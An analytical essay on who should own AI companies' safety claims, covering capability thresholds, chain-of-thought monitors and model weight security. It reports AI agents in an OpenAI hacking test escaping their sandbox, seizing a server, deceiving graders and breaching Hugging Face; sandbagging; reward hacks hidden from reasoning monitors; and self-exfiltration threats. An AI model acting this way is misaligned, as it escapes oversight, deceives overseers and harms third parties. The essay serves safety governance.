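2. "Our team" builds or adopts automated tests. The biology tests, which domain experts developed, cover five stages from the first idea to the release of the agent, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. OpenAI also sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores suggesting that a model may have reached the capability.
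3. Before release, staff run the tests on the model at its strongest settings, with the best scaffolding available and in a version that hardly ever refuses. They put the results in the Capabilities Report.
4. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and can ask for deeper research, which OpenAI calls a "deep dive". It can also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence.
5. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI describes this as a holistic judgment, which takes into account how sound the tests were as well as the scores.

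The Safety Advisory Group is the only internal role that OpenAI names in these steps. It approves the threat model at the start and makes the judgement at the end, but unnamed staff are responsible for most of the work in between.

Suppose the indicative threshold on a biology test is 60% and the model scores 57%. The testers can vouch for the score, and the Safety Advisory Group can conclude from it that the model is below High. That conclusion depends heavily on whether the questions resemble the real work and on the 60% threshold, which somebody chose before the test. If a novice later uses the model to make a weapon, the testers can reply that they ran the test correctly, and the group can reply that the score was below the agreed level. Both would be right, but nobody would have taken responsibility for inferring from the score that the model lacked the capability.

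OpenAI sensibly treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. But a claim that the model lacks a capability needs an upper bound, so somebody has to decide how far above the test score the model's real ability might be.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. Under this practice, the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability fails when the evidence is uncertain, which is the right default for a safety case. However, OpenAI gives this as an example of what it has done and doesn't promise to do it every time. It also refers to "appropriate safety margins" without specifying who sets them.

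The testers may not control how thoroughly they test, either. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A company spokesperson said its safety practices were still very rigorous. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company had also dropped a promise to test models fine-tuned (given further training) to be better at risky work such as bioengineering. A tester with a few days and no fine-tuned model can report a score honestly but can't vouch that it reflects the model's full ability. Whoever owns the claim would need the authority to refuse to sign it until the testers had more time.

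The owner would also have to keep the claim up to date. OpenAI lists changes that can make an old Capabilities Report inapplicable, such as letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights or adding significant features. Product staff might make some of these changes without thinking of the biology tests. The Safety Advisory Group can settle unclear cases, but somebody has to bring them to the group. At least every six months, OpenAI decides whether the most capable of its models that fall under European rules need an updated Model Report. A claim owner could use that review to confirm that each capability claim still holds.

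### The changing preparedness team

In the first version of its framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI gave much of this work to one team. The Preparedness team was responsible for research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasting, and for regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. Its head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, came closest to owning the company's capability claims.

In July 2024, OpenAI moved Mądry to work on AI reasoning, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over his role. Candela left the role around March 2025. The change became public in mid-April, when he announced on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a team working on health care applications. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and had spread the preparedness work over several teams, covering areas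 such as capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. The second version of the framework, published the same week as Candela's announcement, doesn't mention a Preparedness team.

This arrangement divided staff by function, with some measuring dangerous abilities and others building protections. Under such a division, the committee's chair is the person most likely to see the whole argument about biology, from threat model to safeguards. The spokesperson described Agarwal as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including judgements about which mitigations were necessary. One former employee told Obsolete that even insiders struggled to find out which safety promises the company had made, whether it had kept them and who was responsible for the work. This is one person's recollection, but such confusion is what happens when nobody clearly owns a claim.

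OpenAI then had no dedicated permanent head of preparedness for at least nine months, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). During that time, in June 2025, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, so the claim that they were below it would soon be much harder to defend.

In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new Head of Preparedness to develop threat models, run capability evaluations, set risk thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards or a restricted release. These duties come close to making one person responsible for all the capability claims. That person would be responsible for both the tests and the thresholds, which would be dangerous without a separate reviewer, but the Safety Advisory Group could fill that role. By May 2026, OpenAI listed the Head of Preparedness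 among the posts that could propose changes to its governance framework.

The arrangement appears to have changed again that summer. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and assigned its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological risk and cybersecurity. Constantin, who summarized the report for The Next Web, wrote that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before an initial public offering. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed the account, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and pointed to the research leaders for each risk area who report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

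The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report. As Constantin noted, both accounts have senior staff now leading the work by subject, but they differ on whether this means the team no longer exists. The agreement matters more for ownership, because dividing the work by subject gives each capability claim an obvious candidate for owner, which the 2025 division by function did not. But the spokesperson's statement didn't mention the Head of Preparedness, so it is unclear whether that post still carries the duties listed in the advertisement.

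### One owner or several?

The main advantage of separate owners is that each can be an expert in the claim they own. A biologist can judge whether a laboratory test is realistic but probably can't judge whether a model's attack on a web browser would work outside the test. A single owner of both claims would have to rely on other people for at least one of them. Separate owners also make the company less dependent on one appointment. When Candela left, every capability claim lost its most senior specialist. With separate owners, the biology claim would still have an owner if the cybersecurity lead left.

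But the capability claims share some assumptions, and a specialist may assume that somebody else is checking them. The most important is that the model is trying its best in the tests. A model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, could make every capability claim look true when it is false. OpenAI reports in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra could sandbag without being detected, but stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Even so, they make a low score from such a model weaker evidence that it lacks a capability. Under its framework, OpenAI must test in a way that overcomes sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's real ability. The biology lead and the cybersecurity lead would both need that work, but neither is its obvious owner.

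Capabilities can also combine across subjects. OpenAI warns that a model that can carry out cyberattacks and work alone for long periods might get around the company's sandboxes and monitoring, which could compromise OpenAI's ability to track all other risks. A cybersecurity result can therefore undermine a claim about biology. An integrated team is more likely to notice this than three leads who each write their own part of a report.

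The spokesperson named research leaders for the three risks that OpenAI tests for before each release its framework covers. The framework also lists five areas for further research, including sandbagging, long-range autonomy and the ability to undermine safeguards. The spokesperson didn't name anyone to lead work on these areas, although they affect all three of the main claims.

An integrated head may also have more influence inside the company than a specialist who works inside another team, and so be better placed to hold up a launch. A former senior OpenAI employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. But OpenAI reassigned Mądry without a public announcement, so seniority didn't make the position secure.

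It is probably best for each capability claim to have its own domain owner, and for one other person to own the assumptions the claims share, such as the absence of sandbagging and the quality of elicitation (drawing out a model's full ability). Jain could be that person, since the research leaders all report to Jain as head of safety. But Jain could manage the three domain owners without being responsible for the assumptions behind their claims, and OpenAI has not said whether the job includes that responsibility.

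### Astra becomes Critical

In August 2026, OpenAI had to give up a capability claim about a model it was still developing. It had judged earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to be High in cybersecurity but below Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

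OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could no longer rule this out for Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that a significant number of these workloads were still on hold.

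The announcement shows how quickly a capability claim can become outdated. OpenAI acted on doubt, without waiting for proof that Astra was Critical, in line with the cautious practice in its governance framework. It also published the conclusion within a day.

On 1 September, OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a definite finding that Astra was Critical. Its evidence included a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra may have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. All 20 had become public between June and August. Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing much less text. During the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed.

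Experts then gave Astra harder targets: a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. In the browser, Astra found unknown flaws and combined them to escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control. OpenAI ran the published tests with the less restricted access it planned to give defenders, so the results are a better guide to the model's capabilities than tests of the public version would have been.

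This is strong evidence, but the claim goes further than the evidence does. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while the expert assessments OpenAI described covered a browser and an operating system. Somebody judged that success on these targets would carry over to others. That judgement is reasonable, and a mistake would have done relatively little harm, since wrongly calling a model Critical mainly wastes time and money. If the same person had claimed, on the same amount of evidence, that Astra was *not* Critical, a mistake could have been far more serious.

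OpenAI has not published who made either decision. Both announcements use "we", and neither mentions the Safety Advisory Group or a Capabilities Report. Under the framework, the group should have made the determination, and it may well have. In August, OpenAI also promised to have government agencies and AI safety organizations test Astra's capabilities, but it did not specify in its September post whether their results contributed to the finding.

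Because of this finding, OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra lacked the capability. It had to argue instead that its safeguards were good enough, which it did in the same post. It released the model two days later, on 3 September. Much of the case for release now depended on the staff responsible for those safeguards, whereas for earlier models it had depended on a claim that the capability was missing.

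### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

Anthropic's disputed claim was about how much its AI systems were speeding up the development of new ones. Faster development could leave the company and everyone else less time to deal with new dangers. As Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a model crosses Anthropic's threshold under the July 2026 policy when two conditions hold. The company must observe or expect capabilities advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from a faster supply of computing power or other inputs.

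The size of a speed-up depends heavily on whether one measures researchers' productivity or overall progress. If better algorithms and more computing power each contributed half of the earlier progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms. Progress on algorithms then grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra thinks the true figure may by now be about ten, because the easiest ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. An employee could therefore truthfully say that AI had made researchers ten times as productive while the company truthfully said that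 overall progress had not yet doubled.

In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, as Brinsa describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

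In May, METR (2026) published a review of the equivalent section in Anthropic's February report, along with an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public text. For the August report, Anthropic gave METR the private version and extensive internal data. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

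These two findings are compatible because Anthropic's threshold is an early warning, which a model can cross well before anyone expects a catastrophe. The disagreement still matters because a warning is only useful if the company announces it on time.

METR published a broader study the same day, 5 November. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. The researchers had seen data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and had interviewed staff. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study or see the unredacted report, concluded from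 the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

The evidence leaves room for doubt, since a range of 1.3 to 3 includes values well below two. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether METR or Anthropic interpreted the evidence better in August.

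On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 filing that it had met the threshold. Earlier that month, it had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so it didn't concede that METR was right about the July models.

Anthropic didn't name the person who made this decision. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have approved the August report, and the Officer is also responsible for interpreting the threshold. But neither duty covers the step that caused the problem in August. The estimate was just below two, with a real chance of being above it, and somebody turned it into the statement "not yet by a factor of 2". A claim owner would have been responsible for that wording as well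 as for the estimate.

The misalignment part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight numbered claims, some with numbered claims beneath them, which would make it easier to name an owner for each. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic could put a job title beside each number, and do the same for its claims about automated research. The owner of those claims would need to be responsible for a forecast as well as for test results, because progress that Anthropic expects but has not yet seen can meet its threshold.

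## Who owns the claim that a monitor works?

When a company can no longer argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability, as happened with Astra, it has to rely on safeguards. One of the most common is a monitor, which is software (often another AI model) that checks what a model is doing and raises an alarm. Many monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts.

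The engineers who build a monitor control only part of what makes it work, though they seem the obvious owners of the claim that it does. Other teams decide whether to run the monitor on their experiments, and other staff respond to its alarms. The people who train the model can also unintentionally make its reasoning less informative.

### Four claims in one

"The monitor works" combines four claims:

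1. Coverage: the monitor runs on all the activity in which serious harm could begin.
2. Detection: it raises an alarm when the behaviour it is meant to catch occurs.
3. Response: someone acts on the alarm before the harm grows too large.
4. Signal: nothing in training has made the model's reasoning, or whatever else the monitor reads, a poor guide to its behaviour.

*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) lists three measures that Google DeepMind uses for its internal monitoring: the share of traffic monitored, the share of misaligned behaviour caught, and the time to respond. These match the first three claims. A damaged signal would lower the measured share of misaligned behaviour caught only if Google DeepMind tested the monitor on misaligned behaviour it had found another way.

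The claim that every training run and test is monitored should probably belong to whoever runs the company's computing clusters. All of them need those machines, so that person can refuse to start one without a monitor. But the monitoring team may never hear about a small experiment by three researchers.

The head of the monitoring team can own the claim that the monitor detects misbehaviour, because the team can plant known examples and count how many the monitor finds. The claim that someone will respond to what it detects needs an owner, such as the head of security, who has staff on duty at all hours and the authority to stop other people's work.

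The claim about the signal is the hardest to assign. The training team decides what to reward, but its main aim is usually a more capable model. The monitoring team has more reason to protect the signal but doesn't control the rewards. The head of training is probably best placed to keep this claim true and so should probably own it, with someone from the monitoring team as reviewer. Since the monitor fails if any of the four claims is false, a more senior person should own the combined claim. At OpenAI, this could plausibly be the Head of Safety Systems.

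### OpenAI's Safeguards Reports

At OpenAI, a claim that a monitor works would normally appear in the Safeguards Report, which matches each route to severe harm with safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. For each safeguard, OpenAI also chooses a measure of how well it works and sets a minimum level, called the efficacy threshold.

Suppose one route to harm is that a user gets the model's help with a cyberattack over several weeks. The safeguard might be a monitor on conversations, the measure might be the share of staged attacks it catches within a day, and the efficacy threshold might be 95%. The residual risk would include the attacks the monitor misses and those that do their damage in less than a day.

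This format would suit claim owners because each route to harm is narrow enough for one person to understand. But the framework doesn't specify who chooses the efficacy threshold or who is responsible for each safeguard. If the people who built a monitor also choose its threshold, they have an incentive to choose one they already know it can meet.

OpenAI also gives examples of claims that a company could make about its safeguards. Some concern malicious users and others concern a misaligned model, one that causes harm by itself. Two are about monitoring:

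- Usage monitoring: automated and human checks stop malicious users in time to keep the harm below an unacceptable scale.
- System oversight: AI and human oversight of the model's actions "detects and prevents execution of harm or subversion of safeguards".

Each claim combines detection with response, so at least two teams have to make it true. The system oversight claim is stricter than the usage monitoring claim because it requires preventing the harm, while usage monitoring allows some harm below the unacceptable level. Both also depend on coverage and the signal, though neither is explicit in the claims.

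A model still in research can also fall outside this process. The framework covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they substantially advance the capability frontier. OpenAI can also apply it to a version of a model still in development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. For models with High cybersecurity capability, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale" internal deployment. But a model that only a few researchers use and nobody expects to be dangerous might not meet any of these conditions.

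### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that only a few of its staff used. The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. Agents running on the two models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, looking for material to help them solve the tasks. They downloaded four private code repositories.

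Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring wasn't running on the research model because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the breach that its chain-of-thought monitoring had concentrated on staff who used models for coding, not on research runs. The coverage claim was false because somebody had relied on a mistaken capability claim. OpenAI was running the test to find out how capable the model was, but it had already assumed part of the answer when it decided how closely to monitor the model.

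However, the signal available to a chain-of-thought monitor seems to have been good. OpenAI found that the models wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated graders. None of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

Ordinary security tools and staff noticed parts of the problem. Since May, agents had been leaving each other notes on a server that OpenAI had provided for downloading software.

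| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
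| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server | Staff took the server offline and added protections, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on the same system | Staff stopped the ExploitGym tests and linked them to the Hugging Face breach the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The advice on 27 June is easier to understand because hacking during a hacking test can look like the test working as intended. A more serious failure is that information didn't reach the right people. Responders knew about the message board in June, but OpenAI says that in early July it still wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding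 to incidents that the board existed. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI doesn't name the role that approved the restart.

Pachocki's explanation suggests an error of judgement rather than a failure to assign responsibility. A coverage owner who shared the company's low opinion of the model might also have left it unmonitored. But that opinion should have changed after 26 May, when an internal team saw evidence against it. If a specific person had been responsible for coverage, the team would have known whom to tell, and that person would have had to reconsider the decision. OpenAI's planned remedies also point to a failure to assign responsibility. In its August report, it promised to specify which teams must respond to misalignment incidents and to clarify who can pause work, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart.

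OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its detection of such behaviour after studying the incident, and a familiar attack is easier to catch. The estimate also covers only detection, not whether staff would act on an alert. In June, staff received an alarm and decided not to stop the test.

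Another team, the one that chose the test tasks, could have reduced how much misbehaviour the monitor had to catch. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests, and ExploitGym's creators say that some may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The owner of the combined claim therefore needs to hear about faulty tests as well as faulty monitors.

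### The rules that followed

OpenAI's new monitoring includes activation classifiers, which check the model's internal calculations at every token (a word or piece of a word). Constantin reports that they add about 20% to the computing power a run needs. Since August, OpenAI has required the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol. Since 7 August, OpenAI has also used it whenever Astra uses tools. IT Brief New Zealand reported that OpenAI also monitors the chain of thought in all agentic uses of Astra, including training and evaluation.

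The rule for reinforcement learning has a weakness, because monitoring becomes mandatory only after somebody judges that a model is as capable as Sol. A mistake in that kind of judgement left the research model unmonitored. A rule that applies whenever a model uses tools is safer, because staff can check for tool use without estimating the model's capability. The coverage owner will also need protection from other teams, because researchers will have good reason to ask for exemptions if the extra 20% comes out of their own computing budgets.

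OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour, and work stops unless they confirm a false alarm within a further 30 minutes. Under this stopping rule, the responders in June would have had no reason to let the test continue, because the scanning they investigated was real. But the rule might not have applied, because OpenAI describes it as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, and the June alarm came from an ordinary security tool.

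OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the work but doesn't specify which of them decides. Each team might reasonably wait for another to act, especially if stopping would waste an expensive run. OpenAI is building a system that can stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers, but this wouldn't help if people answer and disagree. One person on each shift should have the authority to stop the work without the other teams' agreement.

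OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, groups the company's safeguards by stage:

- During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be sealed off from other systems.
- During internal deployment, it tests the models' alignment and closely monitors their behaviour.
- During external deployment, it protects against misuse and misalignment at scale.

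OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This is a large improvement since July, but "most" implies exceptions, and the coverage owner should keep a list of them with a reason for each.

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that, at the research stage, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and the work stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction. On 9 November, OpenAI had announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

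The 35 seconds measures how long the equipment takes to carry out a stop order. It doesn't include the time someone needs to decide, and in June the on-call staff decided against stopping at all. A response owner should therefore measure the whole period from the first sign of trouble until the model stops, and run drills to find out which steps take the longest. Outsiders may soon be able to test some of this, because OpenAI has invited four organizations to assess its monitoring from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

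The three stages could also have different owners. For instance, research managers could be responsible for coverage during training, and product managers for coverage after release. The owners would then need a formal handover when a model moves between stages, or each might assume that the other was monitoring it.

### A training penalty at Google

A company can monitor everything, answer every alarm, and still lose the signal its monitors depend on. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) disclosed that Google had accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to a model's written reasoning during a training run. The penalty was for shortcuts that get a high score without doing the task as intended.

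The detailed figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong (Cheng, 2026). Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and 126 at the end, the number of unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46. But anyone who judged the model by the words in its reasoning would have seen a 61% improvement.

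Google compared this with a similar run in which it had hidden the model's thoughts, and there the mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall. The evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the effect might be larger or smaller elsewhere. Still, the direction of the effect is worrying because the penalty had a sensible purpose. A training team could introduce such a penalty to reduce cheating, see fewer mentions of cheating and report a success. The monitoring team's earlier test results would then be out of date, even though nobody had changed the monitor.

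Google cited the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. But a rule can't prevent an accident unless someone checks that each training run follows it. The passage Cheng quotes doesn't identify who set the penalty or who could have stopped it. The signal owner could best prevent such a mistake before the run, by checking whether any reward or penalty applies to the model's reasoning and refusing to approve the run if one does.

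Reversing the mistake requires more authority. Removing the penalty halfway through training might not restore the model's earlier openness, so the company might have to return to a version saved before the penalty took effect. This wastes little work in a small experiment but could waste weeks of it in a company's largest run, and the head of training probably couldn't make that decision alone. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a "risk acceptance determination" after the assessment of residual risk. Whoever makes that determination could refuse to accept a model with a damaged signal, provided someone reports the damage.

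OpenAI could face a similar conflict. Its plans after the Hugging Face breach include more chain-of-thought monitoring and more use of alignment reward models, which discourage unsafe behaviour during training. If those reward models scored the written reasoning, they could weaken the evidence that the monitors depend on. The owners of the two projects need to agree on what the reward models may read.

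The signal claim can also turn out to be false even if the model hasn't changed. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any other current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. The signal owner therefore has to repeat the assessment when better tests appear, including for models already in use.

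### Anthropic's plan to log its AI development

Anthropic plans to monitor its development process as well as its models. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promises to reach an "eyes on everything" state for its internal AI development. It will collect logs of all critical development activities in one place and use AI to analyse them for security threats, concerning behaviour by employees or AI systems, and other problems. These problems include training processes or data that conflict with its constitution, the public document that describes how its models should behave.

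Such logs could help with an accident like Google's, because they should record what the company rewarded and penalized. Someone would still have to tell the analysis system to look for penalties on reasoning, because these might not obviously conflict with the constitution. Anthropic will also need someone to decide which activities count as "critical", and that person could make a mistake like the one at OpenAI, where a small research project seemed less important than it was.

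The passage on this plan uses "we" throughout and doesn't name an owner. The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy's implementation and would therefore be responsible for seeing that Anthropic builds the system. But the Officer could do that well without knowing whether the logs are complete or the analysis finds what it should. The four claims need owners here too, and the signal may need particular attention if Anthropic uses its own models to look for misbehaviour by similar models.

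Anthropic ties this plan to its automated-research threshold, which it said in November it had met. It promises to publish the plan's status and any noteworthy findings in its Risk Reports, with review by at least one outside party. The next report should therefore show how much of the system exists, and Anthropic could use it to name the roles responsible.

Choosing the owner will be difficult because the system is also supposed to monitor senior people. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic writes that companies at this threshold will probably need controls that stop even the chief executive from bypassing the internal usage policy. An owner who reports only to the chief executive would find it hard to enforce these controls, so the owner should be able to take a concern directly to the Board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

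## Who owns the claim that model weights are secure?

The natural owner of the claim that model weights are secure is the chief information security officer, who runs a company's defences against hacking and theft. But at an AI company, this officer controls only some of the places where the weights are kept. Copies run in other companies' data centres, on chips that other companies designed, and researchers work with the weights every day. The weights may also have to be secure against people the officer can't easily overrule, including the chief executive.

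Weight theft is harder to fix than most other failures in a safety case. A company can repair a monitor that misses misuse, but it can't recover a stolen copy of the weights.

### Secure against whom?

Defences that stop a criminal gang may not stop an intelligence agency, so the claim means little until the company specifies the attackers. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels. A system at each level can probably stop the following attackers:

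- SL1: amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2: professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
- SL4: leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations, of which the top countries can run more than 100 a year.
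- SL5: the most capable of those institutions when the theft is a top priority.

The ASL-3 security standard that Anthropic put into effect in May 2025 aimed for roughly SL3. It was meant to protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and some employees, but not against states that specifically targeted Anthropic or about ten other groups with state-level resources.

In its current policy, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry once models can replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, or can dramatically speed up AI research, but it doesn't commit to reaching SL4 on its own. Its May 2025 policy had required protection against theft by states once AI dramatically accelerated AI development. That requirement had become a recommendation by November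 2026, when Anthropic said it had met its current version of the threshold. Anthropic's own plan at this threshold includes "moonshot" security research projects, which it said in April 2026 it had launched.

### How long, and which copies?

RAND's experts judged how likely a single operation was to succeed, and RAND warns that the risk is higher if there are many attempts. Suppose a company's defences stop 99% of serious attempts. If it faces 100 independent attempts while the model is worth stealing, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. The claim's owner therefore has to specify the period it covers as well as the attacker.

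It is also hard to know whether the claim is still true. According to RAND, most advanced groups that break into networks go undiscovered for years, so the absence of a known theft is weak evidence that the weights are secure. Attackers are improving too. A criminal gang with a model like OpenAI's Astra could attempt attacks that once needed a state's resources. The security chief should therefore review the claim whenever a model with much better hacking skills appears, whichever company built it.

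RAND lists five settings in which a company may need to protect weights:

- training;
- research on trained models, such as fine-tuning;
- use inside the company;
- public access through the company's servers;
- installation at another organization, which runs the model itself.

A company could protect its public servers well and still have a research copy of the weights stolen. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker said developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND's benchmark rules this out from SL2 upwards. The most dangerous copy may be one the company made for testing and trained to refuse almost nothing, because a thief wouldn't have to remove its safeguards. The claim's owner needs a list of every copy, including research and test copies.

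The claim that model weights are secure, even if true, doesn't cover the methods used to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that someone can pass on some of these methods in a brief conversation or learn them from a glimpse of a screen. If a rival could use them to build an equally dangerous model, the safety case needs a separate claim about the security of these methods. Research managers would probably have to share ownership of that claim, because they decide what each employee needs to know.

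### What a security chief controls

The companies publish little about who runs security. OpenAI's governance framework gives its security chief only the right to propose amendments. Anthropic's policy doesn't mention a security chief, although the company has a deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for an Executive Risk Council, sponsored by its executives, to oversee its security programmes. The council would periodically check whether the company was meeting its obligations, including those under its contracts, its own policies and the law. The plans weren't binding, and the current policy doesn't mention them, so it is unclear whether the council exists. Such a council could settle disputes between security and research, but one person under it would still need to be responsible for the security of the weights.

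Many of those disputes will be about researchers' access. Under its 2024 plans, Anthropic would give employees only temporary access to the weights, after they used a hardware security key, explained why they needed access and got another employee's approval. Researchers would otherwise use tools that don't expose the weights directly. A security chief can build this system, but the head of research influences how many people ask for exceptions and how much delay the company will tolerate. RAND considers it critical to SL3 to reduce the number of people with access, so the head of research has to share the work even if the security chief owns the claim.

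Models used inside the company can also threaten the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose contributors include Clinton and OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey. The draft leaves specific measures against misaligned models to later versions. Those measures shouldn't wait long, since agents at OpenAI had already gained administrator-level control of an internal server by July 2026. Whoever owns the coverage of the company's monitors needs to tell the security chief which internal models can reach the weights.

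The draft also shows how much depends on suppliers. At SL5, a chip should protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around it. But memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on that computer's main processor, and chip makers' commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. An AI company can't fix this alone. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to switch to SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. New security features take years to design into a chip, so a security chief who waits for that decision before asking for the right chips will miss the six-month deadline.

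### The insider exclusion of May 2025

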